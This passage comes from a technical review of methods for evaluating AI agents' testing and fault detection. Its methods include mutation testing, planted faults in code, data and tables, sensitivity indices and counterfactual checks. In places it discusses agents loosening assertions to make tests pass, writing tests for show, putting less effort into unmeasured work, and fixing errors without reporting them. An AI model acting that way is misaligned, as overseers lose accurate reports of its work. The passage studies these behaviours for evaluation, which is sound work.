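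A poor specification does lead to weaker tests, though. For 30 of the programs, the researchers replaced their specification with the developers' documentation. Sol wrote 40% fewer tests, and its mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Some of those mutants may break behaviour that the documentation never mentions, so no tester could fairly be expected to catch them. Still, agents that work from ordinary documentation will probably write tests that check much less of a program's behaviour than the main table suggests.

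Sol killed more mutants at higher reasoning settings. At its lowest setting, it killed 31.3% of the mutants and cost $0.45 per program. At its default setting, it killed 37.7% and cost $0.89, and at its highest, it killed 46.5% and cost about $2.40. Each doubling of the cost therefore added roughly six percentage points. The agents also stopped long before the six-hour limit for each program, and even Opus used only 37 minutes on average.

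Some of the suites were too small, which can explain much of Sol's result. Sol wrote about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites contain, and its score tended to fall as specifications grew longer (a correlation of −0.42 with the number of sections). Opus wrote only 8.9% fewer tests than the reference suites but still missed 44.5% of the mutants, all of which the reference suites caught. Its score was also less strongly correlated with the number of sections (−0.16).

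Four mutants from two of the programs show what the tests lacked. The programs are ast-grep, which searches source code by its structure, and cmatrix, which fills a terminal with falling characters.

| What the mutant does wrong | Claude Opus 5's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol's tests |
|---|---|---|
| ast-grep ignores the second of two files | Search two files: killed | Search one file: survives |
| cmatrix stops when the user asks for all characters in bold | Ask for all bold: killed | Ask for occasional bold: survives |
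| ast-grep misses `await` expressions in JavaScript when the user names no file | Try `await` only in Python, and always name a file: survives | Never try `await`: survives |
| ast-grep produces a script for the Zsh shell when the user asks for one for Elvish, another shell | Check only that the script is long and mentions the commands: survives | Never check an Elvish script: survives |

In one of the six cases where the fault survived, Opus's Elvish test ran the faulty code but accepted the wrong output. In the other five, the suite never tried the input or combination of inputs that would have exposed the fault. The researchers describe missing combinations and edge cases as a common pattern, but they picked these examples, so the proportions mean little.

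#### Faults that every agent missed

Running several agents' tests together helped surprisingly little. Opus's tests alone killed 54% of the 12,130 mutants pooled across programs. Adding the suites by Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised this to 59%, so 41% of the mutants survived all three. If the agents had missed mutants independently, only about 18% would have survived (0.46 × 0.62 × 0.62). Models from three companies evidently overlook many of the same faults, so adding a second agent's tests as a safeguard will help less than you would expect from their separate scores.

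Some of the 41% could be unfair mutants that no sensible tester would catch. Because the researchers wanted each mutant to fail exactly one test, an agent could make the program fail only on the values in that test. To see how much their instructions mattered, they generated mutants for the same target tests with and without an instruction to change the program's logic. One target test adds three domains using hostctl, a tool that manages a computer's list of host names. Without the instruction, the agent wrote a mutant that fails only if the domains are `site1.test`, `site2.test` and `site3.test`. With it, the agent wrote one that drops all but the first of the three domains, whatever they are called.

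Both mutants fail only their target test, so the researchers' main filter can't distinguish them. The researchers used the instruction throughout the benchmark and removed any hard-coded mutants that people and agents found in a further audit. The comparison has two pairs of examples and no scores, so it shows the danger but doesn't measure how many unfair mutants remain.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under test, also wrote the specifications and the mutants. This could help Sol if the wording suits it, or hurt it if it tends to miss the kinds of fault it writes. An algorithm spread the mutants over the specification, which limits the effect because Sol didn't choose which requirements to break.

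#### Agents that made their own mutants

Some agents tested their tests without any instruction to do so. Since they had no program to run, they first wrote one from the specification and tried their tests on it. A few then broke that program deliberately to see whether the tests would notice. The researchers searched the transcripts for both steps:

| Model | Wrote a program | Made mutants | Mutants killed |
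|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 149 of 165 | 33 of 165 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 102 | 12 | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 0 | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58 | 4 | 28.6% |

Opus made mutants most often and had the best score, but Sol hardly ever made them and still beat DeepSeek. These counts are approximate because they come from an automated search for signs such as a command mentioning mutation. Comparing Opus's scores on the 33 programs where it made mutants with its scores on the other 132 would be more informative, though Opus may have chosen to make mutants for programs that were easier to test. Requiring mutants for a random half of the programs would avoid that problem.

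### Tests that agents add to a repair

Agents do better when they test a small change to a program they can run. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 6,728 successful repairs by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real Python issues described earlier. They mainly wanted to know how much unnecessary code agents write, but 81.5% of the repairs also changed a test file, so they used mutation testing to assess those tests.

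They took 271 solved tasks and used a rule-based tool, mutmut, to plant 1,962 small faults in the lines that the agents had changed. Then they ran different sets of tests on the mutants:

| Tests | Mutants killed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests in the files the agent edited | 45.6% | 41.1–50.1% |
| Only the tests the agent added or changed | 68.1% | 63.7–72.5% |
| All tests in those files after the agent's edits | 79.7% | 76.2–83.1% |
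| The benchmark's own tests | 77.1% | 73.6–80.5% |

The first row is an easy comparison, because developers wrote those tests before the repair existed. The benchmark's tests are a better one. They include both the tests that developers wrote for the real fix and older tests from the same project, so they are best compared with all the tests in the files that the agent edited. By that measure, the agents left their projects about as well protected as the benchmark's tests would have. The agents' tests also killed 102 (22.7%) of the mutants that the benchmark's tests missed.

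The agents' tests were much weaker on code that the repair didn't need. Goel and colleagues called a block of code unneeded if the benchmark's tests still passed after they removed it. The agents' tests killed 73.2% of the mutants in needed code and 31.2% of those in unneeded code. The benchmark's tests also killed 31.2% in unneeded code, but largely because the definition selects code that those tests can pass without. The agents had chosen to add this code and could have tested it. Removing an unneeded block changed the program's behaviour in 89% of the cases that the researchers examined.

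Agents rarely saw their tests detect the original bug. The transcript showed a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards in only 8.7% of the repairs with test changes, ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 38.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The 68.1% kill rate means that many of the tests agents hadn't seen fail could still detect faults, though some may be token checks. The study doesn't report mutation scores for individual models, so it can't show whether agents that see their tests fail first write stronger tests.

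### Why 68% and 55% are not on one scale

It would be wrong to conclude from these results that agents test repairs 13 percentage points better than they test new applications. Almost everything else about the two measurements differs as well:

| | TestSuiteBench | Repairs on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent had | A detailed specification but no program | A description of the problem, the code and its existing tests |
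| What the tests had to protect | A whole application | The lines that the agent had just changed |
| How the mutants arose | An agent broke one requirement at a time | Fixed rules changed a constant, condition or statement |
| Which mutants counted | Only those that few reference tests kill | Those that ran, however easy they were to kill |
| Which runs counted | All 165 applications | 271 solved tasks in which the agent had also changed tests |
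| Score of the comparison tests | 100% by design | 77.1% |

The difference in mutants alone could explain the gap. Among the simple faults in the repair study, the benchmark's tests caught 88.5% of changed conditions but only 66.3% of changed constants, so a different mix would have changed the score. Some of the repair study's mutants are probably also equivalent to the original code. TestSuiteBench has no equivalent mutants, but it leaves out most of the easy ones.

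Dividing each result by the score of the comparison tests gives 88% for the repairs and 55.5% for Opus. This corrects for some of the difference in difficulty, but the comparison tests determined which mutants exist in TestSuiteBench and had no influence on the mutants in the repair study.

Counting only solved tasks probably raises the repair figure. The study leaves out runs with a wrong repair, where the agent may have written tests that check for the wrong behaviour, as in the refund example with the misread 14-day limit. The 68.1% therefore describes how well tests protect a correct repair against later damage. It doesn't measure how often an agent's tests would have exposed a bad repair before the agent submitted it. The figure also excludes runs in which the agent wrote no tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed test files in only 45 of its 367 solved tasks, while GPT-6 Astra did so in all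 400.

SWE-Mutation, a 2026 benchmark, also scores agents' tests on mutants, but its scores aren't comparable with those on either of the scales above. According to Egashira and colleagues, it gives agents the code and a single issue to test, and its reference suites average 62 tests per task, compared with 944 in TestSuiteBench.

### Assertions that an emptied function satisfies

Some tests can't distinguish a working function from one that does nothing. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) includes 90 tasks in which an agent has to write tests for a described behaviour in a real project. The agent's tests have to pass on the original code. The evaluators then replace the body of the function under test with a stub, such as a line that always returns true, and the tests have to fail.

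In one task, the function applies a user's rules to incoming mail in paperless-ngx, a document management program. The stub that replaces it does nothing and returns 0 as the number of messages processed. GPT-5.4 wrote a test in which the program had already seen both messages. The test asserted that the function returned 0, that nothing had been processed, and that both messages were still in the mailbox. The test passes with either the working function or the stub, because all three assertions are true in both cases.

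The reference solution tests cases where the function has to do something. For example, a rule that deletes messages should reduce the mailbox from three messages to one, but the emptied function leaves all three.

GPT-5.4's test would catch a program that processed old messages a second time, but a function that does nothing would pass it. The test covers a case where the correct result is "no change" but none where something should happen. Making the assertions stricter wouldn't have helped, because they already required exact values.

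Raghavendra and colleagues examined the best models' failures and often found long sets of tests whose assertions were too weak to detect the missing code. Stronger models tended to write fewer, more targeted tests, which agrees with the earlier evidence that the number of tests is a poor measure of their quality. The models date from April 2026 or earlier.

An emptied function is about the crudest fault a tester could plant, and the researchers call the check coarse. If a test still passes on the emptied function, that is strong evidence that the test is weak, but catching the fault proves little. The refund tests that asserted only "at least zero" would catch a stub that returned nothing, yet they missed seven of the eight mutants.

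An agent also has to satisfy a checklist written by experts, which includes whether the tests cover all the required cases. The models passed the mutation check roughly 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the checklist. GPT-5.4, the best model on these tasks, met all the requirements in 44.4% of its attempts.

### Tests that run but miss faulty calls

Unlike a model that answers in a single step, an agent can run a test, see it fail and revise it. This makes the agent's tests more likely to run, but not necessarily better at finding faults. The clearest evidence concerns *mock objects*, which stand in for parts of a system that would be slow, expensive or risky to use in a test.

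*Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment program that contacts a bank. The test replaces the bank with a mock object, which times out on the first request and approves the second. A correct program then stops, but a faulty one sends a third request after the payment has gone through. Both programs report success, so an assertion about the final result would pass for both. A *mock assertion*, which checks how the program used the mock object, can catch the fault by requiring exactly two requests.

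The researchers collected 165 sets of tests from Java and Python projects, removed everything to do with mock objects, and asked six models on their own and three agents to fill it in again. All three agents used DeepSeek-v4-pro. The table compares that model alone with the lowest and highest results among the three agents. The last two rows give the share of the reference mock assertions that the model or agent reproduced.

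| Measure | DeepSeek alone | DeepSeek as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Java tests that ran and passed | 44.1% | 71.2–88.7% |
| Python tests that ran and passed | 86.5% | 79.2–96.0% |
| Java mock assertions reproduced | 61.2% | 45.7–59.8% |
| Python mock assertions reproduced | 71.8% | 36.6–46.5% |

The agents produced passing Java tests much more often, but they reproduced fewer of the reference assertions in both Java and Python. Some agents ran out of time and delivered nothing, but this can't explain the whole drop. On Python, mini-SWE-agent had the highest pass rate of the three (96.0%) but reproduced the smallest share of assertions (36.6%).

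Ning and colleagues tested fault detection directly by planting faults in the way programs use other components, such as repeating a call, leaving one out or swapping the order of two calls. They kept only faults that ordinary assertions missed and the reference mock assertions caught. They report that agents detected these faults no better than models working alone. Giving agents more time made their tests somewhat more likely to run, but did not bring the mock behaviour closer to the reference.

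Part of the reason may be that the experiment saved a version of an agent's work only once all the tests passed. An agent can make a failing test pass by correcting a mistake or by loosening the assertion that fails, and loosening assertions would produce the pattern in the table. But an assertion that differs from the reference can be just as good, so a lower match doesn't prove that the agents weakened their tests. An evaluator could check by saving every version of the tests during a run and measuring whether the share of mutants killed falls as the share of passing tests rises.

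### Weak design, too little effort or tests for show

Agents generally understood what the programs should do, so much of the weakness in their tests must have another cause. Most of their tests were valid, and their own programs passed most of the reference tests. Giving Sol access to the correct program also didn't improve its mutation score.

Too little reasoning effort explains part of the remaining shortfall. With the same instructions, Sol killed 15 percentage points more mutants at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. It was level with Gemini 3.8 Flash at its default setting but well ahead at its highest. Evaluators should therefore report the setting and the cost alongside a mutation score, because they can matter as much as the choice of model.

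Poor test design best explains the mail-rule test and, given how many tests Opus wrote, the mutants it missed. However, effort and design are hard to separate, because a model that reasons longer may write more tests, choose better ones, or both. An evaluator could separate them by randomly sampling, say, 100 tests from Sol's suites at each setting. If the samples from the highest setting kill no more mutants than the others, the improvement came from quantity alone.

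It is harder to determine whether agents write some tests for show, because a careless test and one meant only to impress get the same mutation score. The agents in TestSuiteBench knew that their tests would be run against mutants, so they had little reason to write tests that only looked thorough, and they still missed many faults. The tests in the repair study came from ordinary repair jobs and killed most of the mutants, which would be unlikely if agents had written them mainly for show. Neither result rules out that agents put less effort into tests they don't expect anyone to measure.

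An experiment could address this by giving agents the same specifications and telling only a random half that their tests will face mutation testing. If the informed agents kill far more mutants with the same amount of compute, the others could have written better tests but didn't. This wouldn't show whether they were trying to look careful or just took the request less seriously. If both groups miss the same faults, lack of skill becomes the more likely explanation.

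## Planting faults in code and data that an agent must review

In mutation testing, the agent writes tests, and the evaluator runs them on faulty programs that the agent never sees. An evaluator can also plant a fault in code the agent has to review, data it has to analyse, or work it has just finished, and score the agent on whether it notices the fault.

In the revenue example, the evaluator could supply a table in which the order worth 400 appears twice and ask for the total. An agent that reports 1,150 without mentioning the repeated order has missed the fault. This method works for material that has no tests, such as spreadsheets and written reports, and it measures both whether an agent looks for errors and whether it can recognise them. But an agent can report faults that don't exist, so the evaluator has to count false alarms too.

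### Preparing the review

The evaluator has four jobs before the first run:

1. Write down each fault and the evidence that reveals it. For the repeated order, the evidence is the order number and its two shipment rows.
2. Confirm that a reviewer with this evidence can find the fault, and that the reviewer stops reporting it once the evaluator removes it.
3. Add clean controls.
4. Decide exactly which reports will count as finding the fault.

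Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight statistical models to predict how patients would fare after a stroke, and made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that greater age, for example, lowered the predicted risk. In the third, the predicted risk jumped abruptly at an arbitrary cut-off. GPT-6 Astra then audited the 24 flawed models and the eight clean ones three times each. It could get predictions from the models but couldn't see inside them.

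During preparation, the researchers found problems that would have spoiled the results. One risk factor they had planned to reverse had almost no effect in its model, so reversing it would have left nothing to find, and they replaced it. Error messages from the agent's tool also exposed the code that added the flaw.

Other researchers use separate checks to catch planted faults that don't work as intended. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez et al., 2026) used a program to measure each edited table again and confirm that the planted pattern was detectable. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu et al., 2026) removed or contradicted the data needed to answer a question, then had a language model that didn't know what had changed try to answer it. Ten experts reviewed the candidates that passed this check, and the final benchmark kept about 86% of them.

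The scoring rule is easiest to apply when the agent must answer in a fixed form. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a program can score audits of research records because each corrupted claim has a known identifier. *DiscoveryAgent* also asked human reviewers to find 36 errors planted in an agent-written paper. They described their findings in their own words, so matching the findings to the planted errors required a separate rubric.

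Liu and Yang had GPT-6 Astra list each problem in a form that a program could check. A reported jump counted as a hit only if it involved the right variable, went in the right direction, and lay close to the planted cut-off. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. The three misses were all audits of the same flawed model, which contained the weakest of the reversed risk factors.

It also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. Across all the audits, the program could check 1,089 reports, and 60% of them failed the researchers' rule, which counted only effects above a certain size, averaged over all patients. The researchers had expected no more than 10% to fail. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count, and only 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model at all. The "clean" models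 had small irregularities, especially the models whose predictions naturally move in steps.

The rule therefore fit the reports poorly. Because the researchers had set it in advance, they still had to publish the 60%, and they labelled the more lenient classification as one they added afterwards. Testing the rule on a few practice runs, then discarding them, would probably have revealed the mismatch.

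Liu and Yang also wrote a simple program that found all 24 of the same flaws, but they knew which three kinds to look for. GPT-6 Astra's instructions named the three kinds too, so its 96% doesn't show how well it would find a kind it wasn't told about. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own detector, which looks for skipped steps when agents extract values from datasheets. The detector found every planted failure, but the researchers had created those failures by withholding exactly the tools whose use it checks. It also flagged none of 207 ordinary results, which is more informative.

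### Five faults in data and how to catch them

Data faults are useful for testing agents because code usually runs on the faulty data without an error. Each fault below also passes a check that an agent might reasonably think is enough.

| Fault | Example | Check that misses it | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows duplicated by a join | An order sent in two parcels appears twice | Look for identical rows; the parcel numbers differ | Compare the number of rows with the number of distinct orders |
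| Mixed units | One warehouse records weights in pounds, the others in kilograms | Look for impossible weights; a 20 kg parcel recorded as 44 is plausible | Compare typical weights for the same product across warehouses |
| Missing values coded as numbers | An unknown delivery time appears as 999 days | Count the empty cells; there are none | List the most common and most extreme values, and look up their codes |
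| A column that leaks the answer | A model predicts which orders customers will return, using a refund date | Test the model on new rows; the refund date is there too | Ask when each value becomes known, and retrain without the suspect column |
| Shifted dates | One warehouse's dates are a day late, so some December sales fall in January | Confirm that every date is valid | Compare a sample of orders with the original receipts |

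An agent can run several checks and still miss the duplicated order. Among other checks, *VDSAgents* (2025), a system of agents for data science, searches for identical rows and requires more than 85% of the rows to remain after cleaning. The duplicated order would pass both checks because its two rows differ and the join adds rows instead of losing them.

Range checks have a similar weakness. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes a test with errors planted in 15% of the records in a scientific database. A check for values outside the plausible range raised no false alarms, but it caught only 38% of the unit errors. Several kinds of check together caught 81% of all errors, and 85% of the values they flagged were actually wrong. Simple programs like these are also a useful baseline for an agent's score.

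Some faults leave every number intact. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) attached correct figures to the wrong store, or swapped the treatment and control groups in an experiment. Checking the size of a number can't reveal these errors, so the agent has to go back to the rows and confirm what the number belongs to. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of selecting patients by visit date when the question concerns diagnosis date. Both columns contain valid dates, so the agent has to compare its query with the question.

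Evaluators should also vary where they put the faults. *CURED* (2026), a demonstration tool for planting errors in tables, can place errors completely at random, according to another column, or according to the value itself. For example, delivery times could be missing for random orders, for one warehouse, or mainly for slow deliveries. All three patterns could leave the same number of gaps, so an agent that only counts gaps won't notice that the average is too low when the slow times are missing.

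### What data agents notice

Agents do well when someone tells them what kind of fault to look for. Jia and colleagues gave six models tables with planted faults and asked questions such as which column marked the bad records. The models answered 83.8% of the data-quality questions correctly.

Agents do much worse when the question doesn't mention a fault. In 1,205 of the TrustDABench questions, Shi and colleagues removed or contradicted something the answer depended on, so the right response was to decline or ask for clarification. An agent got full credit for doing so and giving the right reason, and half credit if it recognised the problem but still offered a speculative answer. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the eight models, at 24.21%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13.58% on these questions, compared with 77.6% on the data-quality questions in SleuthBench.

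The benchmarks differ in other ways, including their tables and scoring, so the warning can't account for the whole gap. When Shi and colleagues used instructions that warned the agents about altered data, scores improved significantly, especially for stronger models, but remained low.

Agents noticed missing information far more often than contradictions. Their average score was 16.49% when something had been deleted and 0.46% when two values for the same fact disagreed or two different columns had the same heading. A missing column often interferes with the calculation, but the calculation can still run on contradictory data. In the failures the researchers examined from one of their two question sets, agents tended to continue once they had a calculation that worked. In about three quarters of these cases, the agent answered without mentioning any problem.

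Similarly, all five agents tested in *AgentCheck* (2026) did worst on faults that produced no error message, such as outdated or contradictory data. When asked for India's current population, three reported a figure from the 2011 census, although the year was in the data. Agents can also react differently from one task to the next. In *BioAgent Bench* (2026), an agent recognised corrupted data in one biology task and stopped, but in a cystic fibrosis task it carried on with scrambled sample information and got the wrong results.

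The benchmark *RADAR* (2025) paired 2,980 tables and questions with five kinds of data fault. The leading models of mid-2025 already did significantly worse when the faults were present.

An agent may notice a fault without reporting it. *When Tools Lie* (2026) describes agents that received a wrong result, recomputed it and gave the right answer without mentioning the error. But a right answer doesn't prove that the agent detected the fault. In one set-up, 11 of 55 agents simply repeated the same command, and the fault had disappeared by then. An evaluator should therefore record the answer and the report separately, and make the fault persist when a command is repeated, unless repeating it is meant to remove the fault.

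### Claims that contradict their own tables

Language models can miss faults that a simple calculation would reveal. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this with tables from two machine-learning papers. A typical claim was that one method beats another on every dataset in a list. The researchers planted 553 faults, for example by swapping two values or raising a competitor's score just enough to make a comparison false. They kept a fault only if it changed exactly the intended cells and made a previously true comparison false.

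One experiment compared ARATEST, a fixed program, with two judges based on GPT-6 Luna, one of which could use a calculator. All three received the claim in both plain and structured form, along with the relevant figures.

| Method | Planted faults found | Correctly rejected the claim for another reason | False alarms on clean controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | 553 (100%) | 0 | 0 of 19 |
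| Model alone | 342 (61.8%) | 127 | 0 of 19 |
| Model with calculator | 319 (57.7%) | 75 | 0 of 19 |

The scores depend heavily on the scoring rule. A judge was credited with finding a fault only if it cited a comparison that the fault affected. If any valid reason for rejecting the claim had counted, the model alone would have scored 85% and the model with a calculator 71%. The strict rule is right for measuring whether a reviewer can locate a particular error, but one counterexample is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the claim is false.

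The calculator result doesn't show that calculators are useless, because the judge used the tool in only 44 of 504 cases, and in 37 of those it then exceeded the experiment's limit on input length. The judges were also inconsistent. Over five attempts, the model alone gave the same verdict each time in 396 cases, while the model with a calculator did so in only 259.

The program's perfect score depends on somebody first translating the claim correctly into a formal rule. In a separate test on 243 research claims, He and colleagues did this and connected the rule to data for only 54. The program also found real errors. One paper stated that its method trained 8.4 times faster than a competitor, but its table gave a ratio of 8.66. The authors confirmed this error and another in a second paper.

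There were only 19 clean controls because in 265 cases the unedited table already contradicted another part of the claim. An evaluator who assumed the originals were correct would have counted valid objections as false alarms. Zero false alarms on 19 controls is also weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since a judge that wrongly rejected 15% of correct claims would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on them.

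In mid-2025, Thorne gave 20 models a profit-and-loss sheet with 12 planted errors (*Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, while ChatGPT-4o mini found two. Many models missed simple errors, such as a unit price of 50 instead of 500 or the misspelling "Decemeber". Another task had four errors in formulas for classifying triangles, and no model found the two in which a formula returned the wrong side. These models are now well out of date, and Thorne didn't count how often they flagged correct cells.

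### Bugs in code, including the agent's own

Code reviews need clean controls too. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) compared models' verdicts on correct and buggy solutions to the same tasks and found that the models often judged correct code to violate the requirements. An evaluation that used only the buggy solutions would have counted this tendency to reject code as success at finding bugs.

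Material for such tests is plentiful. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) provides 12,629 buggy programs, each with its correct counterpart. The researchers trained a language model to imitate typical human mistakes by writing only the change that introduces the bug. The benchmark is meant for testing repairs, but the pairs would work equally well for testing review if the evaluator showed each agent only one version of a program.

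A planted bug can be too easy to find if the agent is told it exists. *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) describes a study by Xinya Du in which Claude Code had to find and fix one planted bug in a script that trains a small language model. It succeeded in all 162 sessions. The grading was sound, because Du reran each repaired script and checked that its error fell within the range for the original. But the agent knew there was a bug, so the study didn't measure whether it would have noticed the bug while doing another job, or how often it would have changed a correct script.

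There is less evidence on errors inserted into an agent's own earlier work. Tao and Yin ran the closest test. They saved transcripts in which a tool had returned wrong information, then asked the agent to review the work. When the agent had access to correct data during the review, it gave the right answer in 47 of 48 attempts. Starting again without the old transcript worked in all 48. The earlier error therefore rarely prevented a right answer on these short tasks, at least when the agent had been asked for a review. Neither approach succeeded when all the relevant data was still wrong.

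Longer projects may be harder. *InquiTree* (2026) occasionally gave research agents a plausible but false experimental result during their work. Many models could tell true results from false ones with only around 50% accuracy when they saw them in isolation, and working through a whole investigation could lower that further. Because the false results came from the test environment, missing them isn't quite the same as overlooking one's own mistake.

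For a more direct test, an evaluator could pause an agent after it has written a script, change one line, and let it continue to its final check. The evaluator must make the same change in the agent's transcript. Otherwise the agent may notice only that the file differs from what it wrote, which tests its memory more than its checking. Half the runs should have the same pause but no change. The evaluator could also give other agents the same faulty script as a colleague's work, to test whether agents are more lenient with code they believe to be their own.

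### Why hits alone mislead

Suppose agent A flags 90% of faulty items and agent B flags 70%. A looks better until we learn that it also flags 80% of clean items, while B flags only 10%. The *sensitivity index* from signal detection theory combines the two rates. If H is the share of faulty items that an agent flags and F the share of clean items, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28. An agent that flags faulty and clean items equally often has a d′ of 0, whether it flags nearly everything or nearly nothing.

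| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items flagged | 90% | 70% |
| Clean items flagged | 80% | 10% |
| d′ | 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44 | 0.52 − (−1.28) = 1.81 |
| Flags that are correct if half the items are faulty | 53% | 88% |
| Flags that are correct if 5% of the items are faulty | 6% | 27% |

The formula assumes that each item arouses some level of suspicion and that the agent flags everything above a threshold. If suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for faulty and clean items, d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. Under this model, if B lowered its threshold enough to catch 90% of the faults, as A does, its false-alarm rate would rise to 30%, still far below A's 80%.

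The last two rows of the table show why d′ isn't enough to decide whether to use an agent. Most real work contains fewer faults than a test set, so a larger share of the flags will be false. With one faulty item in 20, nearly three quarters of B's flags would be wrong. That may be acceptable if each false flag takes a minute to dismiss, but not if it takes an engineer a day to investigate.

A perfect score also causes a problem, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of items before computing each rate, which turns zero false alarms in 19 controls into 0.5/20, or 2.5%.

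Both rates must use the same definition of a flag. The stroke study's results of 69 of 72 and 21 of 24 audits should not be used to calculate d′, because the 69 audits identified the planted flaw, while the 21 reported any problem. Liu and Yang could have made the two rates comparable by also asking for a yes-or-no verdict on whether each model had a serious flaw.

### Estimating the errors that remain

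Evaluators can also use error seeding to estimate how many real errors an agent has probably missed. Suppose an evaluator plants 20 faults in a large report and the agent finds 12 of them, along with nine real errors. If it finds real errors at the same 60% rate, there were 9/0.6 = 15 real errors in all, and six remain. In general, with S planted faults, s of them found, and r real errors found,

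estimated real errors = r × S/s.

Somebody first has to confirm that the nine errors are real. If three were false alarms, the estimate would fall to ten. Finding 12 of the 20 planted faults is also compatible with a true detection rate from about 39% to 78%, so chance alone could put the estimate between 12 and 23.

The formula also assumes that planted and real errors are equally easy to find, and planting more errors doesn't help if they aren't. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model that searched documents for planted errors found 9 of 12 absurd insertions but only 6 of 12 statements whose meaning had been reversed. The samples are small, but suppose the true rates are 75% and 50%. If an evaluator plants absurd sentences in a report whose real errors are plausible reversals, and the model finds 9 real errors, the evaluator will estimate that the report has 9/0.75 = 12 when it probably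 has 18. The estimate will be too high if the planted faults are subtler than the real ones, as they may be when an adversary chooses them.

Some items are hard for every agent. *Taxi* (2026) examined four agents that had to decide which of 2,737 warnings from a code scanner were real. All four were wrong about 574 of them, while about 120 would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Nearly half of the 574 came from one project whose answer key may be wrong, but without that project all four were still wrong about 309 warnings, compared with an expected 65 or so.

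Shared blind spots are an even bigger problem for a version of the method that needs no planted faults and instead estimates the total number of errors from the overlap between two agents' findings. Suppose one agent finds 12 real errors, another finds ten, and eight are on both lists. The second agent found eight of the first agent's 12 errors, so if it found the same share of all errors, the total is 10 × 12/8 = 15. But if both agents tend to find the same easy errors, the overlap will be large and the estimate too low.

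The best planted faults for this purpose are copies of errors that people have found in similar work, in roughly the same proportions. If there are enough of them, the evaluator can calculate a separate estimate for each kind of error. But planted faults can't include kinds of error that nobody has found, so the estimated total is more likely to be too low than too high.

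## Testing whether a check changes what the agent does

An agent can run a good check and ignore the result. In the revenue example, the agent could compare its total of 1,150 with the ledger's 750 and still report 1,150. A transcript can show that an agent edited its work after a failed check, but not that the failure caused the edit, since the agent might have revised the same lines without it. To test whether it did, an evaluator has to change one thing in the run and compare what the agent does next. The evaluator can change the work before the check, change the result the check returns, or remove the check.

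### Changing the work before the check

In this test, proposed earlier for an agent's own script, the evaluator pauses each run before the agent's final check and plants a fault in half of them. The other half serve as a control, because agents sometimes rewrite correct work too. In the revenue example, if agents repair the join in 60% of the runs with the fault and rewrite it in 10% of the runs without it, the fault raises the rate at which they change the join by about 50 percentage points.

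This experiment tests every step from running the check to repairing the fault, so a bad result doesn't show which step failed. The agent may have skipped the check, run one that couldn't detect the fault, or seen the mismatch and carried on. The result also depends on how obvious the fault is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged explicit tool errors in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%.

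An agent can also appear to withstand a fault it never encountered. *When Tools Lie* excluded 27 of its 248 trials because the agent never used the tool whose result was to be corrupted. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), wrong values seemed to have no effect on two models, but one rarely ran any tools and the other mostly made invalid calls.

### Switching the result

To isolate the agent's response to a result, the evaluator changes the result the agent sees without changing the work. The evaluator saves the run just after the check finishes, replaces "pass" with "fail" in the output, and lets the agent continue.

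The restored run has to match the original in every other respect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that researchers should measure and report this match. *ReplayRCA* (2026) replaces single actions in failed runs. It first repeats every recorded action before the replaced one and requires each output to match the original byte for byte. It also uses a placebo, which keeps the agent's original action and lets the agent continue afresh, because models rarely continue in exactly the same way twice and some runs would end differently even without a change. When an evaluator switches a check's result, the placebo is a replay that keeps the original "pass".

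Switching only from pass to fail can make a good agent look bad. If the work is right, the "fail" is false, and a careful agent may investigate, find nothing wrong and keep its answer. Its final answer is then the same as that of an agent that ignored the result. Testing all four combinations, and reading what the agent does next, separates these cases:

| Agent's total | Result the agent sees | Good response | Bad response |
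|---|---|---|---|
| 750 (right) | Matches the ledger | Report 750 | Change correct work |
| 750 (right) | Doesn't match (switched) | Investigate and keep 750 | Alter the total to satisfy the check |
| 1,150 (wrong) | Doesn't match the ledger | Find the repeated order and report 750 | Report 1,150 anyway |
| 1,150 (wrong) | Matches (switched) | Find the fault by another check | None: reporting 1,150 shows only that the agent relied on this check |

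Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ran a large experiment similar to this one. They gave ten models chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the code from the previous one. Hidden tests graded every request, but the agents didn't see the results. In another version, an agent that failed a request was told that verification had failed and got one chance to repair the code.

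Without the message, agents repaired 8% to 30% of the newly failing tests at the next request, depending on the model. With it, they repaired 28% to 60%. Restarting from the same code without the message didn't help, which suggests that the improvement came from the message rather than the fresh start.

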